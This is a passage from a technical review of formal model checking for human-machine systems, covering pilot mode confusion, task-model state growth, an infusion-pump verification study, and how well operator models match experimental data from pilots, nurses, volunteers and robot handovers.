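| Abstract state | Altitude in a replay with a target of 5,000 feet |
|---|---|
| climb, far | 4,600 |
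| climb, near | 4,700 |
| capture, near (the pilot turns the wheel) | 4,800 |
| plain climb, near | 4,900 |
| plain climb, at | 5,000 |
| plain climb, above | 5,100 |

No refinement can remove this counterexample, so the designers have to change either the autopilot or what the pilot can do.

### Two real autopilots

The cancelled capture imitates the MD-88 incident, which Rushby modelled even more coarsely. His model contains no altitudes, only one event for getting near the target altitude and another for reaching it. Its largest version has only 14 states.

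Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, explain the same surprise through abstraction. They give the pilot's mental model three states: altitude hold, capture active and capture not active. The machine has four, because capture is active both when it is armed and waiting and when the autopilot is already levelling off. To compare the machine with the mental model, they merge these two states into one. Selecting vertical speed while capture is active has no effect on capture in the mental model, but in the merged machine capture can either stay active or become inactive.

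The pilot's mental model is therefore a faulty abstraction of the machine, because it merges two states that respond differently to the same control. A bisimulation would have kept those states separate. Rushby and colleagues point out that mental models should leave things out, and a pilot may know about the levelling-off mode but treat it as an internal detail of how capture works, even though in this case it determines whether the aircraft stops climbing.

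*Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions* (Rushby, 2016) describes a refinement loop that Rushby carried out by hand on the speed protection of the Airbus A320. If the aircraft goes too fast during a descent, this function changes the autopilot's mode, switching to a climb if the altitude set on the panel is above the aircraft. Rushby replaced the equations of flight with crude relations, such as the aircraft gaining altitude when its nose points up. The model raises an alarm if the aircraft climbs more than 90 feet in one step while the pilots intend to descend.

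The first counterexample was spurious because the airspeed jumped from 200 to 401 in a single step, just over the limit of 400, and later fell to zero. Rushby added constraints that limit changes in speed to 10 per step and tie altitude more closely to pitch. The second counterexample was believable. The aircraft is flying at 3,000 feet with 3,291 set on the panel. The pilots start a descent and extend the flaps. Extending the flaps lowers the speed limit from 400 to 180, so the aircraft, at a speed of about 200, is now too fast and the autopilot switches to a climb.

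Rushby, working with Gabriel Gelman and Karen Feigh, reproduced the scenario in a simulator. Tarom Flight 381, an Airbus A310 flying from Bucharest to Paris Orly, had climbed steeply in this way on 24 September 1994, and Airbus later modified the speed protection because of this and similar incidents. The incident came long before the model, so the result is a rediscovery, but it shows that a model this crude can still contain the fault.

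Rushby calls the approach sound because it includes all real behaviours. That holds only if every constraint is true of every flight. The refined model excludes gusts that change the airspeed by more than 10 in a step. It also excludes pilots who extend the flaps in level flight, because the modelled pilots extend them only when they intend to descend. These omissions matter little when the aim is to find faults, but a proof of safety would hold only if the omitted behaviours never occurred. Rushby also mentions constraints that only steer the search towards a more plausible counterexample, and suggests keeping them in a separate module. Anyone who wanted a proof would have to remove them.

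### What the operator must distinguish

A pilot can predict what the machine will do only if the display lets them tell apart the states that matter. Degani and Heymann published a test for this in 2002. The test uses their two state diagrams, one of the machine and one of the operator's model, along with a description of the display and a list of the machine states that the operator has to tell apart for the task. It runs the two diagrams side by side, and the operator's model changes state only on events that the operator causes or can see on the display. The design fails if the operator's model ever indicates one kind of state while the machine is in another, if the machine can make a relevant change that the model lacks, or if the model includes a change that the machine won't make.

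On the MD-88, a second window showed the new mode when the first went blank. A pilot who read both windows and knew the rule could have predicted what the vertical speed wheel would do, so the display contained enough information and the fault lay in the pilot's model. Training could not have helped if the only indication had been a "capture active" lamp that was lit in both states. Rushby notes that Degani and Heymann found a similarly inadequate display in an autopilot then in use. The test does not cover whether anyone will notice the information in time, and the MD-88 captain had almost no time to notice it.

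Sébastien Combéfis, Charles Pecheur and colleagues looked for the smallest mental model that is good enough to operate a given machine. Their criterion, "full control", compares machine and mental model after every sequence of events that both allow:

commands in the mental model = commands the machine accepts

observations in the mental model ⊇ observations the machine can produce

The operator must know exactly which commands will work and must expect everything the machine might display. Expecting a message that never comes does no harm, and allowing for this lets more states be merged.

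In the autopilot's original design, the vertical speed wheel works while the aircraft is far from its target and does nothing during capture. A pilot who needs to know only when the wheel works can manage with a mental model of two states, "wheel live" and "wheel dead", and switch between them when the mode display changes. If the display didn't show capture mode, the wheel could be live or dead after the same sequence of observations. No mental model could then meet the criterion, and the designers would have to change the machine.

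Combéfis and Pecheur computed minimal models in 2009 with a variant of bisimulation. Two years later, with Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Michael Feary, they tried a learning algorithm. Neither method was clearly better on their examples, but the learning algorithm could handle more types of systems and give designers feedback when no adequate mental model existed.

Full control does not guarantee a useful mental model when every button works in every state. A mental model with a single state that permits all commands and expects all observations then meets both conditions, but the operator cannot use it to predict what the buttons will do. The designer still has to specify which modes the operator must tell apart, as Degani and Heymann's test requires.

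### Leaving out what people do

The refined autopilot model still has 6,561 combinations of pilot actions. An engineer can remove these combinations, leaving 24 states, either by letting the pilot take any of the eight actions at any moment without recording which are under way, or by deleting the actions.

Letting the pilot do anything gives an over-approximation, but deleting the pilot's actions is unsound, as the version with the cancelled capture shows. In the detailed model, turning the wheel leads from "capture, near" to "plain climb, near". The model without pilot actions has no such transition, so the proof's step h(sᵢ) → h(sᵢ₊₁) fails. The search finds no overshoot, so the engineer approves an autopilot that can climb through its target.

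Modeling the pilot as unrestricted may instead cause false alarms. If the operating procedure forbids touching the wheel during capture, a search of the 24-state model will still find an overshoot that a pilot following the procedure would never cause. Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on how reliably pilots follow the procedure, which can't be determined by searching the model.

A machine that shares control with a person may also need a model of that person. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, by Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, derives a model of a driver following another car on a single-lane road. The driver is a program in ACT-R, a framework that simulates perception, memory and decisions in cycles of typically 50 milliseconds. The learning algorithm L* gives this simulated driver sequences of inputs and records the responses. Each input is one of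 four levels of time headway, the gap to the car in front divided by the follower's speed. L* merges input histories into one state if the driver responds identically to every input sequence tested after them. The resulting model has 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level.

The researchers then treated the drive as a game between the automation and everything it does not control, including the driver, the other car and sensor errors. A program searched for a strategy that keeps the follower behind the leader until the destination, whatever the other side does within the model. It found one that leaves the driver alone when there is no hazard, gives a hint when the risk is low, and brakes when the risk is high. In a simulated drive, the driver chose to accelerate when only 15 units behind the leader, and the controller braked instead.

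If no safe strategy exists, the designer can refine the driver model or give the automation more ways to intervene. A more detailed driver model may help because the right response depends on the driver's condition. A slight alert might be enough if the automation detects inattention early, but emergency braking is necessary if the driver doesn't respond.

A strategy that wins against the learned model might still fail with the simulated driver, because L* learns from a finite number of coarse runs and can miss behaviour. The model also gives exactly one response to each input history, whereas a person may react differently on another day. The framework therefore tests the strategy against the full simulated driver and returns any failures to the learning algorithm. The three researchers had not yet applied this loop in their driving study, and it is not guaranteed to converge. When an over-approximation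 is refined instead, passing the check is conclusive because the abstraction includes all behaviour from the start. Behaviour missing from a learned model is found only if a simulation happens to produce it.

The learned responses also include which mental rules the simulated driver applied, and a car cannot measure those. The paper suggests measuring gaze direction or facial expressions instead, so the level of detail in the driver model also depends on what the sensors can detect.

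### Choosing a level

The property being checked determines the minimum detail a model needs. Checking a pilot's belief about capture requires no altitudes, while checking for an overshoot requires four values for the distance to the target. Proving that the aircraft eventually arrives requires either the exact distance or an added assumption that a climb doesn't stay "far" forever. Leveson and Palmer had described the pilot's expectation as a property of this last kind, in which arming capture leads to acquiring the altitude and holding it. Rushby chose to compare modes instead, because representing the climb would have made the model much more complex.

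If pilots act on a displayed value, the model must either keep that value or let them act at any time. The model must also be able to represent the errors that the analysis is meant to find. Mode confusion, for example, requires a variable for the mode the pilot believes is active, which can differ from the actual mode. If an engineer drops that variable to reduce the number of states, mode confusion can't occur in the model.

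Merging more states produces more false alarms, which are harder to investigate when the model includes people. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, discuss such limitations and tradeoffs for a programmable medical pump. For a circuit or a program, the tool replays the counterexample in the detailed design, which takes computer time. Pilots have no detailed design to replay it in. An analyst can try the scenario in a simulator or with a cognitive model, but finding out whether real pilots would act that way requires observing them. It is much easier to add a constraint that forbids the action that caused the alarm. This removes the alarm, but the proof then depends on an untested assumption about people.

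## Measured growth in models that include a human operator

When an engineer adds a human operator to a model, how fast the model grows depends on how the engineer describes the operator's work. Matthew Bolton, Ellen Bass and their colleagues measured this growth using a notation called the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), which they also used for the driver in the cruise-control study.

An EOFM is a tree of activities and single actions, each of which is ready, executing or done. *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods* (Bolton, 2010) describes the task of turning off a pain-medication pump. The operator first stops the infusion by pressing the stop button twice, then presses the on/off button twice. The activity "Stop infusion" may start only if the display shows that treatment is running (its precondition), and it ends when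 the display no longer shows this (its completion condition). If no treatment was running, the activity goes straight from ready to done without a key press.

Each activity also has a rule, called a decomposition operator, that sets how many of its parts the person must carry out, in what order, and whether they may overlap. In 2011 Bolton and colleagues measured how models grow under these rules. They gave one activity between 2 and 24 actions and translated it into the language of SAL, a set of model-checking tools from SRI International. The translation used a three-valued variable for every activity and action. They then ran a full search.

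| Rule for the actions | States, 8 actions | States, 24 actions | Time, 24 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the same moment | 10 | 10 | 0.7 s |
| All, in a fixed order | 38 | 102 | 2.6 s |
| Exactly one | 52 | 148 | 3.1 s |
| All, one at a time in any order | 2,564 | 436 million | 5.8 s |
| All, with any overlap | 13,126 | 565 billion | 21 s |
| One or more, with any overlap | 13,634 | 565 billion | 146 s |

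The counts follow simple formulas. If n actions may overlap freely and the operator must do them all, there are 2 × 3ⁿ + 4 states, because each action can be at any of its three stages regardless of the others. If the order is fixed, there are only 4n + 6 states. The altitude autopilot's eight pilot actions, with their 6,561 combinations, are therefore close to the worst case. The last two rows of the table have almost the same number of states, but one search took seven times as long as the other.

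### A smaller translation of the same tasks

The 2011 translation gives every activity its own variable, although an activity's state usually follows from the states of its actions. The activity is ready if all its actions are ready, done if they are all done, and executing otherwise. Bolton, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the scalability of formal human–automation interaction verification analyses*, therefore dropped most of the activity variables. They kept one wherever the actions' states don't determine the activity's state, for example when a completion condition may still be false after the last action. Their new translation also skips the intermediate steps in which an activity changes state but the person does nothing, because these steps add states and cannot affect the machine.

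The researchers compared the two translations on models containing one to ten copies of a small task. The task has two optional parts that may overlap, and each part contains one optional action. The operator works on one task at a time. The researchers checked the property that an activity is never both ready and executing. This is true by design, so the model checker has to search every state.

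| Tasks | States, old | Time, old | States, new | Time, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 0.06 s | 18 | 0.04 s |
| 4 | 308,000 | 2.1 s | 480 | 0.18 s |
| 7 | 524 million | 48 s | 6,528 | 0.62 s |
| 10 | 740 billion | 42,889 s | 73,728 | 1.6 s |

With ten tasks, a search that had taken nearly 12 hours finished in under two seconds.

Most of the saving comes from tasks that are already over. In the old translation, each part of a finished task can be in three conditions: never started, finished with its action, or finished without it. Two parts give nine combinations, and a task that hasn't begun adds a tenth. While a task is under way, each part has six possible conditions, which makes 36 combinations. For n tasks, with at most one under way, the number of states is

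2 × (10ⁿ + n × 36 × 10ⁿ⁻¹)

The factor of two probably comes from the signals that the operator and the interface exchange. The new translation marks all of a task's actions as done when the task ends. A task that is not under way then has two possible conditions instead of ten, and a task that is under way has seven:

2 × (2ⁿ + n × 7 × 2ⁿ⁻¹)

These two formulas reproduce all twenty published state counts. The curves that Bolton and colleagues fitted to the counts grow about 12-fold per task for the old translation and 2.5-fold for the new one. The formulas imply that these rates would fall towards 10-fold and 2-fold as more tasks are added. Growth remains exponential because the model still has to record separately whether the operator has finished each task.

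The operator's work is the same in both translations, so the ten-million-fold difference at ten tasks comes entirely from the encoding. A state count measures one encoding of a task, and the running time also depends on the tool. All the running times in these benchmarks come from SAL's symbolic model checker, and a checker that visits states one by one might have ranked the models differently.

A smaller translation is useful only if it allows the same behaviour. The researchers tested this on small tasks with three actions, using nearly all of the ordering rules. For each task they used the model checker to find which of 26 possible action sequences could occur, and the results were always the same for both translations. The two translations also gave the same verdicts on several models from earlier studies. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the translations agree on every task.

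Models of actual devices generally shrank less. The model of a pilot's landing checklist went from 231 states to 193, the cruise-control model from 11,964 to 5,162, and the model of a radiation therapy machine from 31,968 to 7,200. The exception was a version of the pain-medication pump, which has the most complex task model of the group. It shrank from about 4.1 million states to 15,388, and its checking time fell from 90 seconds to 5.6. Most of the other models, including some of communication between crews and controllers, became about half as large and took about half as long to check. The benchmark with ten tasks is therefore a poor guide to the reductions an engineer would see on a typical model.

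### Miscommunication and operator error

All of these device models assume that people follow the procedure. EOFM can also generate miscommunication, in which a speaker conveys the wrong information, a listener receives the wrong information, or both. The analyst sets the maximum number of such failures, and the model checker tries every way in which they could occur. The 2016 benchmarks include three procedures by which an air traffic controller and two pilots agree on a change of heading. With the new translation, the state counts were:

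| Miscommunications allowed | Procedure 1 | Procedure 2 | Procedure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,371 | 2,390 | 1,221 |
| 1 | 39,844 | 35,843 | 20,734 |
| 2 | 713,299 | 156,087 | 103,678 |
| 3 | 1,483,300 | 635,336 | 343,966 |

The first permitted failure multiplies the number of states by 15 to 17. In procedure 3, the second failure multiplies it by five and the third by 3.3. Bolton and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, and their curves fit well, but each curve is fitted to only four points. If a procedure has a fixed number of messages, growth must level off once all of them are allowed to fail.

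These searches were still quick, and the longest took 11 seconds. But the new translation's advantage shrinks as the limit rises. For procedure 3, the old model is 2.6 times as large as the new one without miscommunication, but only 1.14 times as large with three failures. The new translation saves states in the task tree but generates miscommunication in the same way as the old one.

Bolton had earlier developed two ways of adding operator errors to a correct task model. The first changes single actions, following Erik Hollnagel's classification of the visible forms of error, such as leaving out or repeating an action. The second, based on James Reason's work on slips of attention, adds transitions to the task model so that an activity can start, repeat or end at the wrong time. Searches with generated errors found violations in models of the radiation therapy machine, the pump and an aircraft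 on approach, but did not test whether real operators make the same errors.

Here too the analyst has to limit the number of errors. As a rough illustration, suppose a pilot has a checklist of eight actions and at each step can do the right action, skip it, do it twice, or do one of the other seven instead. There is one way through the checklist with no errors, but there are 73 with at most one error, 2,341 with at most two, and 43,165 with at most three. Many of these runs pass through the same states, so the number of states grows more slowly. Still, Bolton and colleagues wrote in 2016 that generating such errors scales poorly as the limit rises. They had not yet adapted either method to the new translation.

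### The infusion pump

The pump study is the most detailed account of how to make a model of this kind small enough to check. Bolton and Bass modeled the Baxter Ipump, a bedside pump that gives pain medication and lets patients request doses themselves. It has a small display, a key lock and eight buttons. They wanted to find out whether people who follow the pump's documentation can program the available prescriptions correctly. They began with an operator who could press any button at any time, and planned to add a realistic one later.

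They used two properties. The first is that nobody can start a treatment that matches the prescription. This should be false, and a counterexample is a sequence of key presses that programs the pump correctly. The second is a safety property, that the pump never runs in a mode that allows patient-requested doses with no delay between them. Because this should be true, the checker has to search every state.

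The intended model, which covered the full range of prescriptions, produced no result for either property. SAL took more than 24 hours to turn the model into decision diagrams and then ran out of memory during the search. The pump has few buttons, but the operator uses them to set many numbers, including doses, flow rates, the delay between doses and an hourly limit. In the model, each number could be anything from 0 to 99,999, so two of them have ten billion combinations.

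The operator changes the pump's numbers one digit at a time, and a model of that task needs the digits. Bolton therefore rejected engineers' common practice of merging large numbers into ranges such as "low" and "high". The interface had stored numbers as digits and the automation had stored them as ordinary numbers, so the researchers first removed this duplication. They also replaced decimals with whole numbers ten times as large and capped each variable at the maximum the real pump allows. These changes made the diagrams faster to build without reducing the number of reachable states.

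To reduce that number, they had to remove parts of the pump:

- They cut the prescriptions to four, all for continuous delivery, with two choices of initial dose and two flow rates.
- They fixed the unit at millilitres, so the model could no longer represent someone choosing the wrong unit or entering the wrong drug concentration.
- They left out priming, in which the operator clears air from the tube, and the delivery of the initial dose, which the operator can interrupt.
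- They removed the lock and the security code, which alone had a thousand possible values.
- The screen no longer went blank after three seconds without a key press, and the alert for a pump left in programming mode disappeared with it.

Checking the reduced model produced a counterexample to the first property after 5.9 hours, including 5.4 hours spent building the diagrams. The safety check again ran out of memory.

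In the next version the operator could set only the dose and the delay, turn the pump on and off, and start and stop treatment. The longest delay fell from 240 minutes to 60, so two digits were enough for every number. This left room for more prescriptions, with 99 possible doses and five delays. The checker now took six seconds to program a prescription and 129 seconds to prove the safety property, covering 78.8 billion states in the proof. The model now represented a basic pump of this type rather than the Ipump. Bolton acknowledges that verifying the Ipump itself might require a different approach.

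Finally, Bolton and Bass replaced the unrestricted operator with one who follows six procedures from the pump's manual and training materials.

| Basic pump | Unrestricted operator | Operator who follows the procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Time to program a prescription | 6 s | 57 s |
| States in the safety check | 78.8 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Steps needed to reach every state | 259 | 437 |
| Time for the safety check | 129 s | 10.6 hours |

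The number of states fell by 98% because an operator who follows the procedures never presses most of the possible sequences of buttons, but the check took almost 300 times as long. The model needed 48 more variables to track the operator's progress through the procedures, and the search had to go further from the initial states. In a symbolic checker, a large set of states with a regular structure can have a smaller decision diagram than a much smaller, irregular set. This probably explains much of the slowdown, but Bolton left investigation of the causes for later work.

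The 10.6-hour check proved nothing about the safety property that the shorter check had not already proved. The unrestricted operator can press any sequence of buttons that the trained one can, so it is an over-approximation, and a proof that something never happens with the unrestricted operator also holds for the trained one. A realistic task model is worth the extra checking time when the property depends on what the operator does. For example, one pump property in the later benchmarks is that whenever treatment is running, the programmed prescription matches the one prescribed. An operator who presses buttons at random would soon violate it.

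The first property is much weaker than that. A counterexample to it shows that the procedures can lead to a correctly programmed pump at least once, while a nurse needs them to work every time.

Published state counts overstate what model checking can handle, because they come from models small enough for the check to finish. In their 2013 review, Bolton and colleagues describe formal verification as proving properties of an "appropriately scaled model". The pump study shows how much scaling this can involve, and the researchers reported their failed attempts. Most state counts are published without such reports, so they don't show how often a first model is too large or what the researchers removed from it.

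### Search teams and air taxis

Larger teams do not always lead to larger counts. *Modeling UASs for Role Fusion and Human Machine Interface Optimization* (Gledhill, Mercer and Goodrich, 2013) models a team that uses a drone to look for people lost in the wilderness. The model is written in 3,804 lines of Java and includes a mission manager, a drone operator, a video operator, two screens, the drone and the wider search organisation. Its main source of uncertainty is time, because 69 tasks and events can vary in duration. Landing, for example, takes from 60 to 1,800 time units.

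The researchers could not try every duration, so they tried a few:

| Durations tried for each task or event | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Longest only | 16 | negligible |
| Shortest only | 124 | negligible |
| Shortest and longest | 3,911 | 6 s |
| Shortest, mean and longest | 51,344 | 52 s |

The search with the shortest and longest durations found a combination that sent the team's communication into an endless loop. The protocol worked only if certain delays occurred in the right order. Gledhill and colleagues corrected it, and the counts in the last two rows are for the corrected version. But these models leave out behaviour that the full model allows, so finding no errors in them does not show that the full model has none. For example, searching them would miss a failure that occurs only when landing takes 700 time units.

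The team made some of its findings while writing the model, before it ran the model checker. While the video operator marks a possible sighting, the video keeps running, so the operator may miss the lost person. Field trials had not revealed this because they used several video feeds and observers, which a real search with few resources would probably lack.

Model size is still a practical concern in recent work. The driver model that Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle published in 2025 has only 13 states. *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shrinks multi-agent models that have clocks before passing them to UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems. Computing the smaller model took less than a second in every case. *UPPAAi* (2026) connects an AI assistant to the same model checker. One session, about sorting boxes, took 17 minutes and four main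 prompts. However, one check ran past its time limit and blocked every request, even after a stop command in the editor. The user also had to choose the scale of the model.

An engineer can also avoid building the combined model. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, studied an air taxi with a human pilot and a software copilot that warns of unreliable position sensors. They wrote down what each member of the team guarantees and proved that the team is safe if those guarantees hold. Separately, they translated the copilot's program for another model checker, nuXmv, and ran 50 queries on it, the longest of which took 140 steps.

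The work exposed nine errors, five of them in the copilot's design. For instance, the copilot could recommend switching to a sensor without checking that the new sensor was reliable. Two errors were in the translation. In one, a variable had the wrong type, so the model checker "proved" properties that should have failed. The team noticed because it had included properties it knew to be false.

Checking the parts separately kept the models manageable, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues could run nuXmv only on the copilot. In the proof, the pilot is guaranteed to agree or disagree with every warning one step after it appears. The researchers left late or missing responses for future work.

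## How well formal models of operators match real people

Real pilots sometimes respond later than Bhattacharyya and colleagues' air-taxi proof assumes, and rechecking the proof would never reveal this. A model checker can determine whether a property follows from a model of a person, but only observation can show whether the model is right about people.

How closely the model must match people depends on what the engineer wants to conclude. An over-approximation, such as Bolton and Bass's unrestricted pump operator, is enough to prove that something never happens. Estimating how often something happens also requires the right frequencies, so the unrestricted operator can't be used to estimate how often nurses program the wrong dose.

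### What each kind of model predicts

| Kind of model | What it predicts | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task model | Which actions follow the procedure, and in what order | Manuals, interviews, observation of trained operators |
| Error taxonomy | Which departures from the procedure are possible | Error records, to show which ones people make and how often |
| Rule-based cognitive model | At which steps slips are likely, and why | Experiments that vary one condition, such as memory load |
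| Workload model | When the work demands more than the person can give | Ratings or measurements for each task and each combination of tasks |
| Trust model | When the person relies on the automation or takes over | Records of reliance as the automation's reliability changes |
| Belief model | What the person thinks the machine is doing | Questionnaires, or actions that reveal beliefs |

Task models need the least data, but most describe only correct behaviour. Cognitive models can explain errors, but they are large, and engineers have to simplify them before a model checker can use them. Askarpour (2020) notes in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* that SOAR, a cognitive framework, permits only one operation at a time, so it cannot represent a worker who signals to a robot while walking towards it. Models that give each action a probability need large datasets, and the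 available ones are often too coarse. For example, phone and camera data may show a worker crossing a room but not handing a part to a robot.

Wang and Pinto found no accepted formal definition of workload, and performance is a poor measure of it because people often try harder when a task gets harder, and may do worse when they have too little to do. Analysts also can't add up the workload of two tasks, and typically have to collect new ratings for the combination. This is awkward for model checking, which explores a great many combinations.

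Belief models have had little testing. Wang and Pinto describe a model that reproduced the investigators' conclusion about Air France Flight 447, that the pilots believed none of the signals on their displays just before the crash. As with Rushby's first MD-88 result, the finding was already known.

### Slips at a doughnut machine

*Verification-guided modelling of salience and cognitive load* (Rukšėnas, Back and colleagues, 2009) extends an existing formal model of a user with rules based on experimental data. In earlier experiments, people dispatched fire engines in a computer task. Cues on the screen and from habit made the right action stand out, but mental load changed how well the cues worked. The researchers turned this relationship into rules and checked the extended model with the dispatch interface. They then compared the outcome with what people had done, and used the comparison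 to refine the rules and suggest new experiments.

The rules and the data for assessing them came from the same studies, so agreement could not show whether the rules would work for another task. In *Capturing the distinction between task and device errors in a formal model*, Huang, Rukšėnas and colleagues (2011) tested the rules on an experiment designed for another purpose. Participants ran a simulated doughnut machine. For each of five parts of the machine, they had to select the part, enter data and confirm. After making the doughnuts, they had to clean the machine. Selecting and cleaning are "device" steps, which the machine requires but don't seem to contribute to making doughnuts. The other steps are "task" steps. The experiment also varied memory load by having some participants monitor information that faded in and out at the bottom of the screen.

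People made more errors on device steps than on task steps, with or without the extra load. The load increased errors on device steps, while errors on task steps stayed low.

The model rates each step as high or low on five inputs: how strongly habit prompts the step, how central it is to the goal, how visible it is, how difficult it is, and how much else the person has to deal with. Rules combine these into a salience for each possible action. At each point the modelled user may take any of the plausible actions, and the model checker explores all of them. The output is therefore a set of possible errors without rates, so Huang and colleagues could compare only the pattern of errors with that of real people.

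The model reproduced the difference between device and task errors, and it distinguished failures to select a part from failures to clean the machine at the end. The first result is weaker than it seems because the researchers had marked the device steps by hand as less central to the goal, following the experimenters' own classification. More detailed data from the same experiment showed that the model did not correctly predict errors at the individual selection steps. Its inputs probably explain part of this. All five selection steps had the same settings except for difficulty, which was high for the two parts of the machine that involved mental arithmetic, so the model had little room to produce five different error rates. Huang and colleagues concluded that new experiments were needed to identify what other factors affected the errors.

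The errors that Bolton (2012) generated from task models need a different test, one that measures how many of the errors people make were generated and how many of the generated errors people make. Trying every omission and repetition almost guarantees a good result on the first measure but can give a very poor one on the second. Askarpour reports that writing such error types into a formal model by hand produced too many false results, and suggests giving each type a probability, which requires data on how often people make each error.

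### Two tasks at once

Broccia, Milazzo and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of a Simulation Algorithm for Safety-Critical Human Multitasking*, tested a model of divided attention on 26 volunteers. In one browser tab, a pellet moved at random along a chain of nine rings, and the volunteers had to keep it off the red rings at the ends. In another, they had to find letters on a keyboard that changed after each letter. They could see only one tab at a time, and each volunteer did 54 trials of varying difficulty.

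In the model, the chance that a person turns to a task is proportional to

mental load × perceived danger × (time since last attended + 1)

Suppose two tasks are equally demanding and seem equally dangerous. If the person has just attended to one and has left the other unattended for four seconds, the tasks' weights are 1 and 5, so the person switches with probability 5/6.

The volunteers spent between 48% and 66% of their time on the pellet. Those who spent less time on it made 3.4 errors on average, and the others made 1.8. For the simulation, the researchers divided the volunteers into six groups by working memory and by time spent on the pellet. They took the speed of finding letters from the recorded data and fitted the other parameters. The fitted value for perceived danger was 40 for people who watched the pellet more and 4 for people who watched it less. This tenfold difference corresponds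 to a difference of at most 18 percentage points in how people divided their time. The researchers could not have set the parameter by asking people how dangerous the task felt.

The same volunteers supplied both the parameters and the comparison, so a good match shows only that the formula can describe them. Showing that it can predict what other people will do would require a new group. In *An executable formal framework for safety-critical human multitasking*, Broccia and Milazzo (2018) had used model checking on a related model to show that a navigation system could keep a driver's attention off the road for too long. The experiment with the volunteers tested a simplified simulator on a browser game, so the result about drivers is still a prediction.

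### A robot hands over a table leg

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) compares model checking, simulation and experiments on the same task. If the methods disagree, at least one of the models, requirements or tools is wrong, and the researchers look for the cause.

Their robot, BERT 2, picks up a table leg and holds it out. The person says they are ready, looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot should let go only if its sensors confirm the person's gaze, the pressure on the leg and the position of the hand. The researchers wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory.

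The first formal model gave a success rate of 99.9995%. It assumed that the person never makes a mistake and that the sensors, which the researchers guessed to be 95% reliable, can keep retrying for 100 seconds. In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mainly because the robot sometimes dropped the leg, a failure the formal model had left out. The real robot then picked up and carried the object 100 times and dropped it three times. Finally, ten volunteers did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. In the other 12, the robot lost its grip twice, failed to register the pull seven times, and misjudged the position of the hand three times.

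The researchers gave the simulator more realistic physics and imitated the sensor faults. In 500 new runs, 87.8% of the handovers succeeded. They corrected the formal model in stages:

| Version of the formal model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor error rates | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor error rates | 99.9995% |
| Each sensor takes only one reading per handover | 90.0% |
| Robot drops the leg in 2% of handovers | 88.2% |
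| Robot's software crashes in 0.2% of handovers | 88.0% |

Measured error rates made no difference at first because they were rates per handover, and the model applied them to each of many readings. The final figure is just the product of four success rates:

91/98 × 95/98 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

Three of these came from the same hundred handovers that the result was supposed to match, so the close agreement is weak evidence that the model would predict the result of a new experiment. Webster and colleagues give the average of the three methods as 87.9%, plus or minus 0.1. But even if all 100 handovers were independent, the experiment alone would leave a plausible range of about 80% to 93% for the true rate. That range still excludes the factory target of 95%.

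The disagreements were more useful than the final agreement because they exposed the dropped objects and the mistake about sensor readings. The larger set of simulations also revealed a crash in the robot's control software, which the volunteers never encountered.

In the formal model, the person is always perfectly reliable. All seven pressure failures occurred when volunteers pulled more gently than usual, so part of what the model treats as sensor error is variation between people. The error rate comes from tests with ten volunteers, eight of whom had experience in robotics, and could well differ for other users.

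The researchers also checked that the robot never hands over the leg to someone who isn't ready. The formal model gave this a probability of 1, but the modelled person is always ready, and the researchers had set the rate of false "ready" signals to zero because none had occurred in the experiment. None could have occurred, since every volunteer was ready every time, so the volunteers provided no evidence about this requirement.

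*Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proposes a similar loop for a robot arm and a worker who assemble parts together. When formal and experimental runs differ, engineers revise the model of the worker, the interaction rules or the timing limits, until none of these needs to change. Revising the timing limits is riskiest because loosening one can remove a disagreement without improving the model of the worker.

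### Uncertainty about people

Wang and Pinto mainly criticize formal human models for their weak support for uncertainty. This uncertainty can come from chance, as when an operator may take two seconds or twenty to respond, or from gaps in knowledge, as when an operator doesn't know what the machine is doing. Simulation models usually handle chance well, but they also handle gaps in knowledge poorly. Wang and Pinto also found few formal models of people working with autonomous systems, for example in single-pilot aircraft. They recommend languages that combine time, probability and belief, but warn that the resulting checks would become intractable.

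Some later work includes chance. *Explainable Human-Machine Teaming using Model Checking and Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, 2023) models a hospital robot that escorts patients and carries equipment for a doctor. Patients tire as they walk and recover as they stand, at random rates that depend on age and health. They may also ignore the robot's suggestions, with a probability that depends on whether they are "focused", "nominal" or "inattentive". The researchers estimate the chance of success from many random runs of the model. Because this is too slow to use during operation, they train a classifier to predict the outcome.

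The classifier's accuracy is judged against the model checker's verdicts. The classifier could reproduce every verdict and still be wrong about patients if, for example, inattentive patients ignore the robot more often than the model assumes. An uncertain parameter still needs a value or a range, and probabilistic analysis addresses the consequences of choosing a range.

Formal models often rely on expert judgement for their numbers. The robot-assisted dressing study *Plenty to FRET About* defined "high accuracy" in detecting collisions as a probability of at least 0.9, and "timely" in one requirement as within 30 seconds. Both numbers came from an expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. A model checker can test these thresholds, but it would not report a violation if a user needed a faster response.

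### Predictors learned from data

Another way to model people is to train a model on a large record of their choices. Binz and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They made their model, Centaur, by further training a 70-billion-parameter language model on data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur reads a description of the experiment and a person's choices so far, and predicts their next choice.

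Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose data it had not seen better than specialised cognitive models did in almost every experiment. Its average error score (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice) was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64% and 57%. Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure.

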